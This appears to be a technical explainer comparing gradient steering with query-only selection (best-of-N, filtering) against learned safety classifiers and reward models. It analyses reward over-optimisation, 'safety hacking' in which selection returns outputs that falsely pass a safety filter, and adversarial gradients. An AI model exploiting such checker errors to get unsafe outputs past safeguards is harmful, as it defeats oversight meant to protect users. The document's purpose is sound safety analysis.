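# Steering generation with the gradients of a learned norm checker: risks compared with query-only use

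## Norm checkers and the two ways of using them

A norm checker is a trained model that scores how well an output complies with a rule. Developers use norm checkers to stop chatbots from giving dangerous instructions, to make image generators follow a content policy, or to rank draft answers by how much people would probably like them. Depending on their field, researchers call these models safety classifiers, guard models, reward models, attribute models or energy functions.

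A system can use a checker with a generator (the language, image or action model whose outputs have to comply) in two ways. In query-only use, the system gets the checker's score for a finished output, then returns the output, discards it or picks a better-scoring one. In gradient steering, the system differentiates the score while the output is still being generated, computes which small change would raise the score, and makes that change. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, give the usual argument for steering, which is that selection can only find what the generator already produces, so selection alone will not recover good answers where they are rare. But checkers make mistakes, and a method that seeks high scores may find outputs that the checker wrongly rates highly.

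### The checker and the true norm

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind chatbot that interviews patients by text but must not give them "individualized medical advice". It leaves every decision to a physician who reviews the case afterwards. The paper defines such advice as either a diagnosis tailored to the patient or a tailored recommendation, whether for a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits. A second component, a language model prompted with this definition and many examples, screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any reply that contains advice, at most three times per turn. This is an example of query-only use, because the screener works on finished text and no one computes its gradients.

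Here x is the patient's message, y is a reply, p(y | x) is the probability that the generator gives that reply, and c(x, y) is the checker's score, where a higher score means the reply is more compliant. A typical safety classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, which is compared with a threshold to reach a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a reply scoring 0.7 passes and one scoring 0.3 fails.

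The true norm is the standard that the checker approximates, here the definition of advice as a careful physician would apply it. The system needs a checker because it has no direct access to that standard. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) formalizes this distinction with an unknown function that returns 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones, and a learned proxy whose score the system compares with a threshold.

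A checker can make two kinds of error. A false pass is an output that the checker accepts but the true norm forbids, such as "many people with your symptoms find it helps to take the tablet at night", which is treatment advice dressed as general information. A false alarm is an output that the checker blocks but the true norm allows. For example, a crude checker might block "Which tablets do you take, and at what dose?", which mentions a dose but gives no advice. Raising the threshold reduces false passes but increases false alarms.

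Checkers can have similar rates of one type of error but very different rates of the other. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a test of guard models on medical questions, which are the patient's side of the exchange, so the test doesn't quite match the running example. Two widely used guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. In the DeepMind trial, which used actors as patients, raters found no individualized advice in 90.0% of the chatbot's consultations. In the rest, either the screener missed some advice or the rewrites failed to remove it. Early-career physicians under the same rule followed it in 71.7% of their consultations.

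### What the gradient is, and why words lack one

The gradient of a checker's score is a list of numbers, one for each number in the input, giving the rate at which the score changes as that input number increases. Suppose a checker takes two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and gives the score 3h₁ − h₂. Its gradient is (3, −1), so adding 0.1 to h₁ raises the score by 0.3, and adding 0.1 to h₂ lowers it by 0.1. A step in the direction (3, −1) raises the score more than any other step of the same length. Real checkers are nonlinear, so their gradients vary with the input and are reliable only for small steps. Software computes the gradient with a backward pass, as it does when training a neural network, but with respect to the checker's input instead of its weights.

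A derivative requires an input that can change by very small amounts. A pixel's brightness can change this way, and so can hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally at every step. There is no derivative with respect to text, because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is one hundredth of the way from "may" to "should".

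Researchers work around this by differentiating with respect to something that stands in for the tokens. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, adjust the generator's logits, which are its raw scores for every vocabulary entry at every position. Their method, SEA, uses the straight-through estimator. The forward pass gives the checker the single likeliest token at each position, but the backward pass computes the gradient as if the checker had received a smooth blend of all the tokens. The gradient therefore belongs to a slightly different function from the one that produced the score. Lin and Zhang instead represent each token as a row of zeros with a single 1, and use the derivative with respect to each entry to estimate the effect of swapping in another token. The estimate is rough because a swap is a large step. They found that reward models'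 token-level gradients can be "noisy or semantically inconsistent".

### One target, two routes

Selection and steering look like different activities, but under common assumptions they aim at the same thing. That thing is the tilted distribution, the generator's own distribution reweighted in favour of high scores:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(s · c(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and s, the steering strength, sets how strongly the score affects the probabilities. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on steering image and protein generators, presents several methods as approximations to this formula. They include best-of-N, which samples N outputs and returns the highest-scoring one, and classifier guidance, which adds a classifier's gradient at each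 step of image generation.

To see the effect of s, suppose a patient asks whether to double a blood-pressure tablet. The generator has two possible replies. With probability 0.8 it names a dose, which the checker scores 0, and with probability 0.2 it defers to the physician, which the checker scores 1. At s = 3, the deferral's weight becomes 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.02 while the other reply's weight stays at 0.8, so the probability of deferring rises to 4.02 / 4.82 ≈ 0.83.

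The standard measure of how far this has moved the generator is the KL divergence. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one, and it is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. At s = 3 it is 0.83 × ln(0.83/0.2) + 0.17 × ln(0.17/0.8), or about 0.93 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Steering strength s | Probability of deferring | KL divergence from the generator (nats) |
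|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1.61 |

The tilted distribution has a special status because it buys the most score for a given amount of movement. For any distribution π over replies, a line of algebra gives

s · (average score under π) − KL(π ‖ p) = ln Z − KL(π ‖ q)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the left side is largest when π equals q. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes the optimum at both ends of the range of s. At s = 0 it is the generator itself, and as s grows without limit it becomes plain maximisation of the score over whatever the generator can produce. Sweeping s across this range traces the best available trade-off.

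Nobody can compute q directly for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. Selection avoids this by sampling. In the tablet example, suppose the system keeps every deferral but keeps a dose-naming reply only with probability e⁻³, about one time in twenty. Deferrals then make up 83% of the kept replies, exactly as in the s = 3 distribution, and each kept reply takes about four drafts. Best-of-N gives nearly the same distribution with N = 8, because the chance that at least one of eight drafts defers is 1 − 0.8⁸, also 0.83. The match is looser with more than two outcomes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* that best-of-N reweights each output by a power of its rank among the generator's outputs, not by an exponential of its score.

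Steering gets round Z by calculus. Take the logarithm of q and differentiate with respect to the output (or its continuous stand-in). Z does not depend on the output, so it drops out:

gradient of ln q = gradient of ln p + s × gradient of c

The first term moves the output towards outputs to which the generator assigns high probability, and the second moves it towards outputs that the checker scores highly. A procedure that takes many small steps along this sum, adding a little random noise each time, eventually draws samples from q. Practical implementations only approximate this procedure. SEA, for instance, runs a fixed number of steps, typically fewer than it would need to converge.

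For both routes, the formula contains the checker's score and nothing about the true norm. Suppose honest deferrals have probability 0.20 and score 0.9, while some false pass has probability 0.01 and scores 1.0. The untouched generator then produces honest deferrals twenty times as often as the false pass. The tilt multiplies the false pass's relative share by e^(0.1s), so the two are about equally likely at s = 30. Best-of-N with 69 drafts also returns the false pass about half the time. Any difference in risk between the routes must come from how each one approximates q and how large an s people use.

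### Training on the score, and fixed vectors

Two neighbouring techniques are easy to confuse with gradient steering. The first is training the generator on the checker's score, as developers do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual training objective, score minus a KL penalty, is maximised by the same tilted distribution. But training changes the generator's weights once for all later replies, whereas steering leaves the weights unchanged and has to be repeated for each reply. Yuan and Xiao's group considers this an advantage of steering, because a developer who changes the reward model has to repeat the training. This training also tends to make query-only use of the checker, since the gradients in standard reinforcement learning run through the generator's own probabilities and the checker supplies only a number.

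The other related method is the fixed steering vector, a direction that researchers work out in advance and add to the generator's hidden states in every conversation, without running a checker during generation. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with its own form of activation steering (changing hidden states during generation to change behaviour). In that method, a safety classifier checks the hidden state at each token. If the state falls on the unsafe side of the classifier's boundary, the classifier's gradient at that state determines the correction. The contrast depends on the checker being nonlinear, because a linear checker has the same gradient direction everywhere, so following it amounts to adding a fixed vector by an adjustable amount.

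### Access and cost

Query-only use needs only the checker's output, so the checker can be a model behind a company's interface, a list of rules, a physics simulation or a person, such as the physician who approves or rejects the final message in the DeepMind system. Gradient steering needs the checker's weights and an unbroken differentiable path from the score back to whatever the system is adjusting. In SEA, the generator's blended tokens are fed straight into the checker, which is simple only when the two models share a vocabulary. The generator has to be open as well. Yuan and colleagues, who scored video clips for physical plausibility, could not steer OpenAI's Sora 2 because it was available only through a remote interface. Choosing the best of 16 Sora 2 clips still raised the model's score on a physics benchmark from 42.30 to 46.43.

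The two uses overlap because a system can estimate a gradient from queries. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) approximates gradients so that its method also works with checkers that have none. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) derives the steering direction from a score-weighted average of sampled outputs, without differentiating the checker. As the weighting tilts further toward high scores, the average approaches the single best sample. Uehara and colleagues suggest combining the two uses, with a rough differentiable checker to generate candidate outputs and a more accurate one, which need not be differentiable, to select among them.

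The evidence on computing time and memory is mixed. In the video study, the backward passes needed for steering multiplied the time per clip by about five, and memory by 2.1 on one generator and 4.3 on another. Best-of-N multiplied time by N and did not change memory use. On the smaller generator, steering alone raised the physics score from 27.76 to 27.88, while the best of four ordinary clips reached 31.87 in somewhat less computing time. This result covers one checker on one benchmark, but it is a fair comparison of how much each method improves the score for the time it takes.

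Gradient steering seems to compare better with query-only use when the output is text. Lin and Zhang timed their method against best-of-64 on 100 prompts per benchmark. Their method took 252 minutes against 201 on short replies, and 367 against 1,293 on long reasoning problems, where it intervened at fewer points. SEA took between 4.7 and 9.2 seconds per reply, depending on its settings, against 7.3 for best-of-64, and it used more memory in every setting. These results depend heavily on the choice of 64 drafts as the baseline. Best-of-8 would need roughly an eighth of the sampling compute, and whether eight drafts are enough depends on how often the generator complies without help.

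## Filtering and choosing among finished outputs

A fair comparison with gradient steering has to count the failures of query-only use. Under some conditions, choosing among more drafts makes it more likely that the chosen draft is one the checker misjudged.

### Blocking and rejection sampling

The simplest system drafts one output, releases it if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise returns a fixed refusal. Another version keeps drafting until an output passes. Both systems remove failing outputs from the generator's distribution without changing the relative probabilities of those that pass. Suppose 39% of a generator's drafts comply and pass, 1% are false passes, and the checker correctly rejects the other 60%. The second system then needs 2.5 drafts on average, and false passes make up 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%, of what it releases. A better checker or a different threshold would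 change that share, but more drafting would not.

Blocking uses only one fact about the score, namely which side of the threshold it falls on. Rejection sampling uses the rest. The system gives each draft a weight that rises with its score, divides the weight by a ceiling M, and keeps the draft with the resulting probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe a version with a fixed budget. The system goes through up to N drafts and returns the first one it keeps, and if it keeps none it returns one more draft regardless of score. (A safety filter would refuse at that point.)

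With exponential weights and no limit on drafts, this is the exact method from the tablet example, but it discards nearly every draft when high-scoring outputs are rare. At steering strength 10 instead of 3, the system would keep the dose-naming reply only about one time in 22,000.

### Best-of-N and its soft version

Best-of-N always generates N drafts and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so we can rank all the generator's possible outputs by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draft is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N lands below u only if all N drafts do, which has probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). With 64 drafts, the returned output is in the top 1% nearly half the time.

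The standard figure for how far best-of-N moves the generator follows from this density. The KL divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)), which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that outputs are continuous, so no two samples are identical, but real generators can write the same thing twice. In the tablet example, where the generator has two replies and defers with probability 0.2, the true divergence for best-of-8 is 0.92 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. As N grows, the true value levels off at 1.61 but the formula's value keeps growing without limit. The formula is nearly right when repeats are unlikely,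 which Beirami and colleagues express as N² times the probability of the most likely output being far below 1. Long replies usually meet this condition at moderate N, but one-word answers don't.

The bound holds however badly the checker errs, and so does a simpler one. Best-of-N can't make any particular output more than N times as likely as it was, because the output first has to appear among the N drafts. The user also receives only text that the generator wrote unaided.

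Soft best-of-N draws the same N drafts but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(s × score). At s = 0 every draft is equally likely, which is the same as sampling from the untouched generator, and as s grows the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result approaches the tilted distribution as N increases. For scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL gap is at most sinh²(s/2)/N, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which soon grows exponentially. At s = 3 with 64 drafts, the gap is at most 0.07 nats. At s = 10, it takes about 5,500 drafts to bring the bound down to 1 nat. Soft selection therefore approximates a gentle tilt well, but it has no useful guarantee for a strong one unless generating thousands of drafts is practical.

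### The coverage limit

The usual case for steering, that selection cannot recover answers the generator rarely gives, has an exact form. If a kind of output has probability r, then N independent drafts all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N, and at least one of them hits it with probability

1 − (1 − r)^N

*Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) gives the short proof and notes that discarding duplicates makes no difference. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) applies the formula to a budget of 110 attempts at a mathematics problem. A model that solves the problem once in a thousand tries has a 10.4% chance of at least one correct attempt. The chance rises to 66.9% for a model that solves it once in a hundred tries, and to 99.6% for one that solves it once in twenty. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/r drafts.

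| Drafts N | KL bound (nats) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 output | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The same arithmetic applies to rare bad outputs, such as the earlier false pass that had probability 0.01 and the top score. Wachi and colleagues calculate that best-of-N returns a false pass of this kind with probability at least 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. If N is large enough to find a rare good answer, it is also large enough to find an equally rare false pass, and the user gets whichever one the checker scores higher.

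Huang and colleagues put both effects into one bound. Let ε be the checker's typical (root-mean-square) error on the generator's ordinary outputs. Let C measure how poorly the generator covers the answers of some better reference policy: it is the average, over the reference's answers, of how many times likelier the reference is to give that answer than the generator is. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the reference by at most

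C/N + ε√N

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the drafts are more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because the selection relies on the checker's scores for more extreme candidates. With a checker error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.08 at N = 64 and 0.32 at N = 1,000. These are worst-case values, but Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the shortfall grows at about this rate.

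They also prove that for any method there are cases where the shortfall is at least a quarter of ε√C, however much computing the method uses. Their framework covers methods that sample and score, but steering relies on the same checker, so it should face the same limit. At best, steering reduces the first term, the wait for a good draft.

### Why quality first rises and then falls

Researchers had often noticed that pushing hard on a learned score eventually makes outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Because human ratings are expensive, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the true norm. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts, ran best-of-N with those, and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score of the winners.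 That score rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the curve

d(α − βd)

fitted well, where α and β are constants that depend on the checker. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at the untouched generator's level at twice that distance. They had chosen this form using data up to N = 1,000, and they then tested it up to N = 60,000. Checkers with more parameters or more training data gave better results. A larger generator gained less from selection, but it did not over-optimise noticeably more.

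Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so they advise against using KL to compare different methods. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A steered generator that stays within the KL of best-of-64 is therefore not necessarily as safe as best-of-64.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains the rise and fall as a winner's curse. Just as the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value, the draft with the highest score tends to be one that the checker overrates. A small N moves selection from the middle of the ranking to its upper part, where outputs really are better, but a large N confines it to the extreme top, where a high score may be due more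 to the checker's mistakes than to quality.

For example, suppose an output's true quality equals its percentile in the checker's ranking, except in the top 5%, where it is zero. The highest-scoring draft then has an average quality of 0.45 with one draft, 0.62 with four, 0.39 with sixteen and 0.04 with sixty-four, while its score keeps rising.

Their procedure for choosing a stopping point, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs that have both the checker's score and a score for true quality. It converts the checker's scores to percentiles, which gives true quality as a function t(u) of the percentile. It then looks for the N at which one more draft stops helping, that is, where the slope of average quality is zero:

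∫₀¹ t(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

Finally, the procedure rounds N to a whole number. In the example above, the solution is 3.9, so the system should stop at four drafts. For soft best-of-N, the procedure holds N fixed and solves for the steering strength instead.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made true quality fall as the score rose within the top 5%. With roughly 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-N with the tuned strength gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also found the rise and fall in true quality with small reward models they had trained on noisy preference labels.

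HedgeTune needs scores for true quality, which a system with a learned checker doesn't have. Khalaf and colleagues propose a one-time calibration with a slower, stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge, so the stopping point depends on how well that model measures true quality.

Their claim that the curve over N has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality is also too broad. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that the curve has no more turns than true quality has along the checker's ranking. A single peak is guaranteed if quality turns only once along the ranking, but if it turns several times, HedgeTune could choose a peak that isn't the highest.

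### How often selection backfires

The winner's curse alone doesn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues showed that if the score is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves, then true quality rises more slowly than the score as N grows but never stops rising. For quality on a bounded scale, Gui and colleagues showed that it levels off under Laplace errors, which are large more often than bell-curve errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but not vanishingly so, an extreme score is almost no evidence of high quality, and the average quality of best-of-N outputs returns to that of the unfiltered generator.

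The outcome can be even worse if the checker errs most on bad outputs. Best-of-N can then do worse than random choice, even when the errors are normally distributed, because the bad outputs, which have the widest errors, come to fill the top of the ranking. In one simulated failure, the checker still had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so good average accuracy does not rule out the problem.

The failure seems uncommon with real checkers and moderate N. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using public sets of 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. For example, selecting with InternLM2-7B lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points and did harm from N = 2 onwards. The tests don't show what would happen with N above 32.

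Huang and colleagues and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also report the fall on grade-school mathematics problems, and Lin and Zhang saw accuracy drop as reward rose in a comparison with their gradient method. The checker probably matters more than the subject. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Gui and colleagues found no clear fall up to 256 drafts when they gave the reward models both the question and the answer. When they gave one model only the answer, its best N dropped from 64 to 4. They caution that the changed input format may have contributed, because the fall disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual layout.

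In theory, several remedies keep the benefit of extra drafts without the fall in quality. Huang and colleagues replace the exponential weights of the tilted distribution with weights that grow only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a cut-off. For a fixed cut-off rule, their guarantee holds however many drafts the system draws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant that provably removes reward hacking, with the warning that it may be too conservative in practice.

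Simply limiting N may do nearly as well. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit for each risky combination and the other half to test it. In the six bad cases, the limits raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, as did soft selection by rank. Like HedgeTune, this method requires some outputs whose true quality is known.

### Safety hacking

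The methods described so far use one checker, but many systems use two. A safety classifier discards some drafts, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Wachi and colleagues study how the errors of the two combine. They define safety hacking as returning an output that passes the learned safety check but violates the true safety standard. Returning nothing because no draft passes does not count as safety hacking.

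The failure rate of the chosen output depends on contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of false passes among the outputs that pass the filter, and it depends on the generator, the classifier and the threshold. Amplification is whatever the ranking adds to that share. If the system picked at random among passing drafts, its failure rate would equal the contamination for any number of drafts N. If it picks the draft with the highest reward, the failure rate also depends on how high the reward model's scores reach among the false passes and among the correct ones.

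Their toy problem uses the proportions from the blocking example above: 39% compliant and passing, 1% false passes and 60% correctly blocked. True quality is 0.8 for the compliant outputs and 0.2 for the false passes. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for compliant outputs and 1.0 for false passes. At N = 1 the failure rate is 0.023, about the share of false passes among the outputs that pass. At N = 8,192 it is 0.9996, and average true quality falls from 0.786 to 0.200.

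Of 8,192 drafts, about 3,200 are compliant, and the highest score among them is around 1.5. Only about 80 are false passes, but their scores vary five times as much, so the highest is around 2.6.

When Wachi and colleagues chose at random among passing drafts, the failure rate stayed near its original level. When they gave false passes the same small error as compliant outputs, the failure rate fell to zero by N = 32, so more drafts made the system safer. At an intermediate error of 0.6, the failure rate was 0.697 at N = 8,192. In this setup, a large N does harm only if false passes have a longer upper tail of scores than compliant outputs.

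The language-model test gave less dramatic results. The test used 714 harmful prompts from public test sets and 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A third classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, stood in for the true norm. The failure rate among returned replies rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, made the rate fall to 6.8% instead. Everything else stayed the same, including the replies, the filter's decisions and the safety labels.

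The ranking model determines the direction, since nothing else differs between the two runs. A failure occurs either when every passing draft is unsafe or when an unsafe draft outscores all the safe ones. The first case accounted for 1.6 percentage points at N = 256 with both reward models, and it becomes rarer as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a safe draft. The second accounted for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. Beaver gave its highest scores disproportionately to unsafe replies that had passed the filter, whereas safe replies reached higher scores under Skywork.

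Changing the filter mattered less. When ShieldGemma replaced Llama Guard, with Beaver as the ranker, the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a modest change given standard errors of about one point. The larger budget also made the system less cautious overall, because the share of cases where no draft passed fell from 14.2% to 1.3%.

Their proposed defence is coverage control, which limits how far the final choice can concentrate on a few of the passing outputs. They measure concentration by the chi-squared divergence χ², the average squared relative change in an output's probability, compared with random choice among passing outputs. If the contamination is κ, the failure rate is at most

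κ + √(χ² · κ(1 − κ))

for any N. To keep χ² bounded, they clip extreme rewards and use the same kind of proportional weights as Huang and colleagues. In the toy problem, with κ = 0.025 and χ² at most 4, the guarantee is a failure rate below 0.34. The observed rate was far lower, between 0.015 and 0.024 at every N. When they loosened the control until it resembled plain maximisation, the rate at N = 8,192 climbed to 0.15.

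Coverage control cannot correct the filter's errors. It does not identify which passing outputs are false passes, so the failure rate is κ even when χ² = 0. It protects against a bad reward model but can increase failures with a good one. With Skywork at N = 256, the controlled method failed 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N, because it limited a ranking that favoured safe replies.

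All of this theory assumes that the system draws its N outputs independently and reads the scores afterwards. It excludes procedures that feed scores back into generation, such as tree search, self-refinement and gradient steering. Wachi and colleagues suspect that repeatedly pushing generation towards high scores amplifies the filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they do not show it.

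## Why a checker's gradient can mislead when its scores are accurate

A checker can score nearly every ordinary output correctly and still give a bad direction for improving one. This possibility is the basis of the argument that gradient steering is riskier than query-only use. The argument has four premises: the checker makes some errors, its gradient points towards those errors as readily as towards real compliance, following the gradient leads to errors that sampling would almost never find, and the generator does not undo the effect of steering. The argument fails if any premise is false, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

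### The checker errs somewhere

Every trained checker makes mistakes, so what matters is how far an ordinary output is from the nearest one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied this distance for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly, but random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value makes it wrong a fraction μ of the time. If the classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold, the nearest error is at distance

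−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. A small colour picture has 3,072 pixel values, so this noise typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy pictures that revealed it.

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error, which becomes 0.48. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no boundary with the same error rate keeps typical noisy pictures further from the errors than a flat one does. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several neural networks and found most of them about as far away as the linear formula predicts. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar link between error rate and distance for any model that classifies points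 on a high-dimensional sphere. Even a classifier with no test error can have errors nearby, according to work that *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reviews.

These results concern noisy images and spheres, and a chatbot's replies may not be distributed in the same way. They also count false alarms as errors, whereas steering towards a higher score can exploit only false passes. The premise still seems sound, but it doesn't establish whether following the gradient leads to false passes.

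### The gradient leads to errors as readily as to compliance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misjudges it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear checker has them if its input is long enough. Suppose the checker multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Raise each input number by a tiny amount ε if its weight is positive, and lower it by ε if its weight is negative. Every change pushes the score up, so the total rises by

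ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.05 and n = 4,096, the score rises by 2.05. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of compliance, this takes an output from a 30% probability of compliance to 77%, although no input number has moved by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.03.

The gradient gives the sign of each change, and for a linear checker the gradient is the list of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. The pattern of changes had no obvious connection, to a human eye, with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

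A linear checker's gradient misleads only if the checker's weights point in the wrong direction. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, considers the case where the true norm is also linear, and shows that a large angle between the two sets of weights is enough to create adversarial examples. When the weights point in the same direction, a step up the checker's gradient is also the most direct step towards real compliance. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable to adversarial examples.

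Real data barely vary in some directions, and a checker's weights in those directions can be badly wrong with little effect on its accuracy. Its gradient can then point well away from the true norm's gradient. If the data varied equally in every direction, high accuracy would rule out a large angle between the two. Two flat boundaries through the centre of such data disagree on a share θ/π of it, where θ is the angle between them in radians. A checker that is right 99% of the time would therefore be off by only 1.8 degrees, and more than 99.9% of each step along its gradient would count towards the true norm.

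### What the proof about arbitrary gradients establishes

A more general argument applies to modern checkers, which are nonlinear. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) prove that two networks can have identical loss on every input and arbitrarily different gradients. The loss is the penalty that training minimises, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. They adapted the proof from Srinivas and Fleuret's *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020).

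A classifier first computes a raw score hⱼ(x) for each label j. It then turns these into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Now build another network by adding the same function g(x) to every raw score. The new probability of label y is

exp(h_y + g) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(h_y) / (exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)) = exp(h_y) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

which is the old one. The factor exp(g) cancels, so the two networks have the same probabilities, loss and accuracy on every input. But the gradient of the raw score h_y has changed by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

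For example, suppose a safety classifier gives an image raw scores of 2 for "complies" and 0 for "violates", which makes the probability of compliance 0.88. Adding 1,000 times the brightness of the top-left pixel to both scores leaves the probability at 0.88, but each raw score's gradient now comes almost entirely from that pixel. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar alteration to VGG19, a standard image classifier. Afterward, heatmaps based on raw scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

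The proof shows that an accurate classifier does not necessarily have sensible gradients. A test that uses only a classifier's probabilities cannot distinguish a network with sensible raw-score gradients from one with absurd ones, and nothing in ordinary training favors the sensible network. The proof does not show that trained checkers have bad gradients, because g was added by hand and nothing in the proof suggests that training would produce it.

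The proof also has a narrower limit that matters a great deal for steering, because as it stands it applies only to systems that steer on a raw score. Kawar and colleagues use it to cast doubt on classifier guidance, but classifier guidance normally follows the gradient of the log-probability. Adding g doesn't change the log-probability anywhere, so it doesn't change that gradient either. Srinivas and Fleuret say explicitly that the gradients of the loss do not change.

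Srinivas and Fleuret have another construction that does affect log-probabilities, but it changes the loss slightly. They add a small, high-frequency ripple, ε · sin(mx), where ε is its height and m its frequency. The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope along each input can change by as much as m · ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, a change of at most 0.001 in the loss can alter each component of the gradient by up to 10.

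### When accuracy does control the gradient

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, use a ripple like this to prove that a classifier's guidance error can grow without limit even as its predictions become more accurate. Guidance error is the average squared distance between the classifier's gradient and the true one. They multiply the true probability of a label by 1 + δ · sin(n·x₁), where x₁ is the first input number and δ = 1/√n. Faster ripples are therefore also shallower, and the classifier becomes more accurate as n grows. In a simulation with 50 input numbers, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities from about 0.02 to 0.002, while the guidance error rose from about 4 to about 300.

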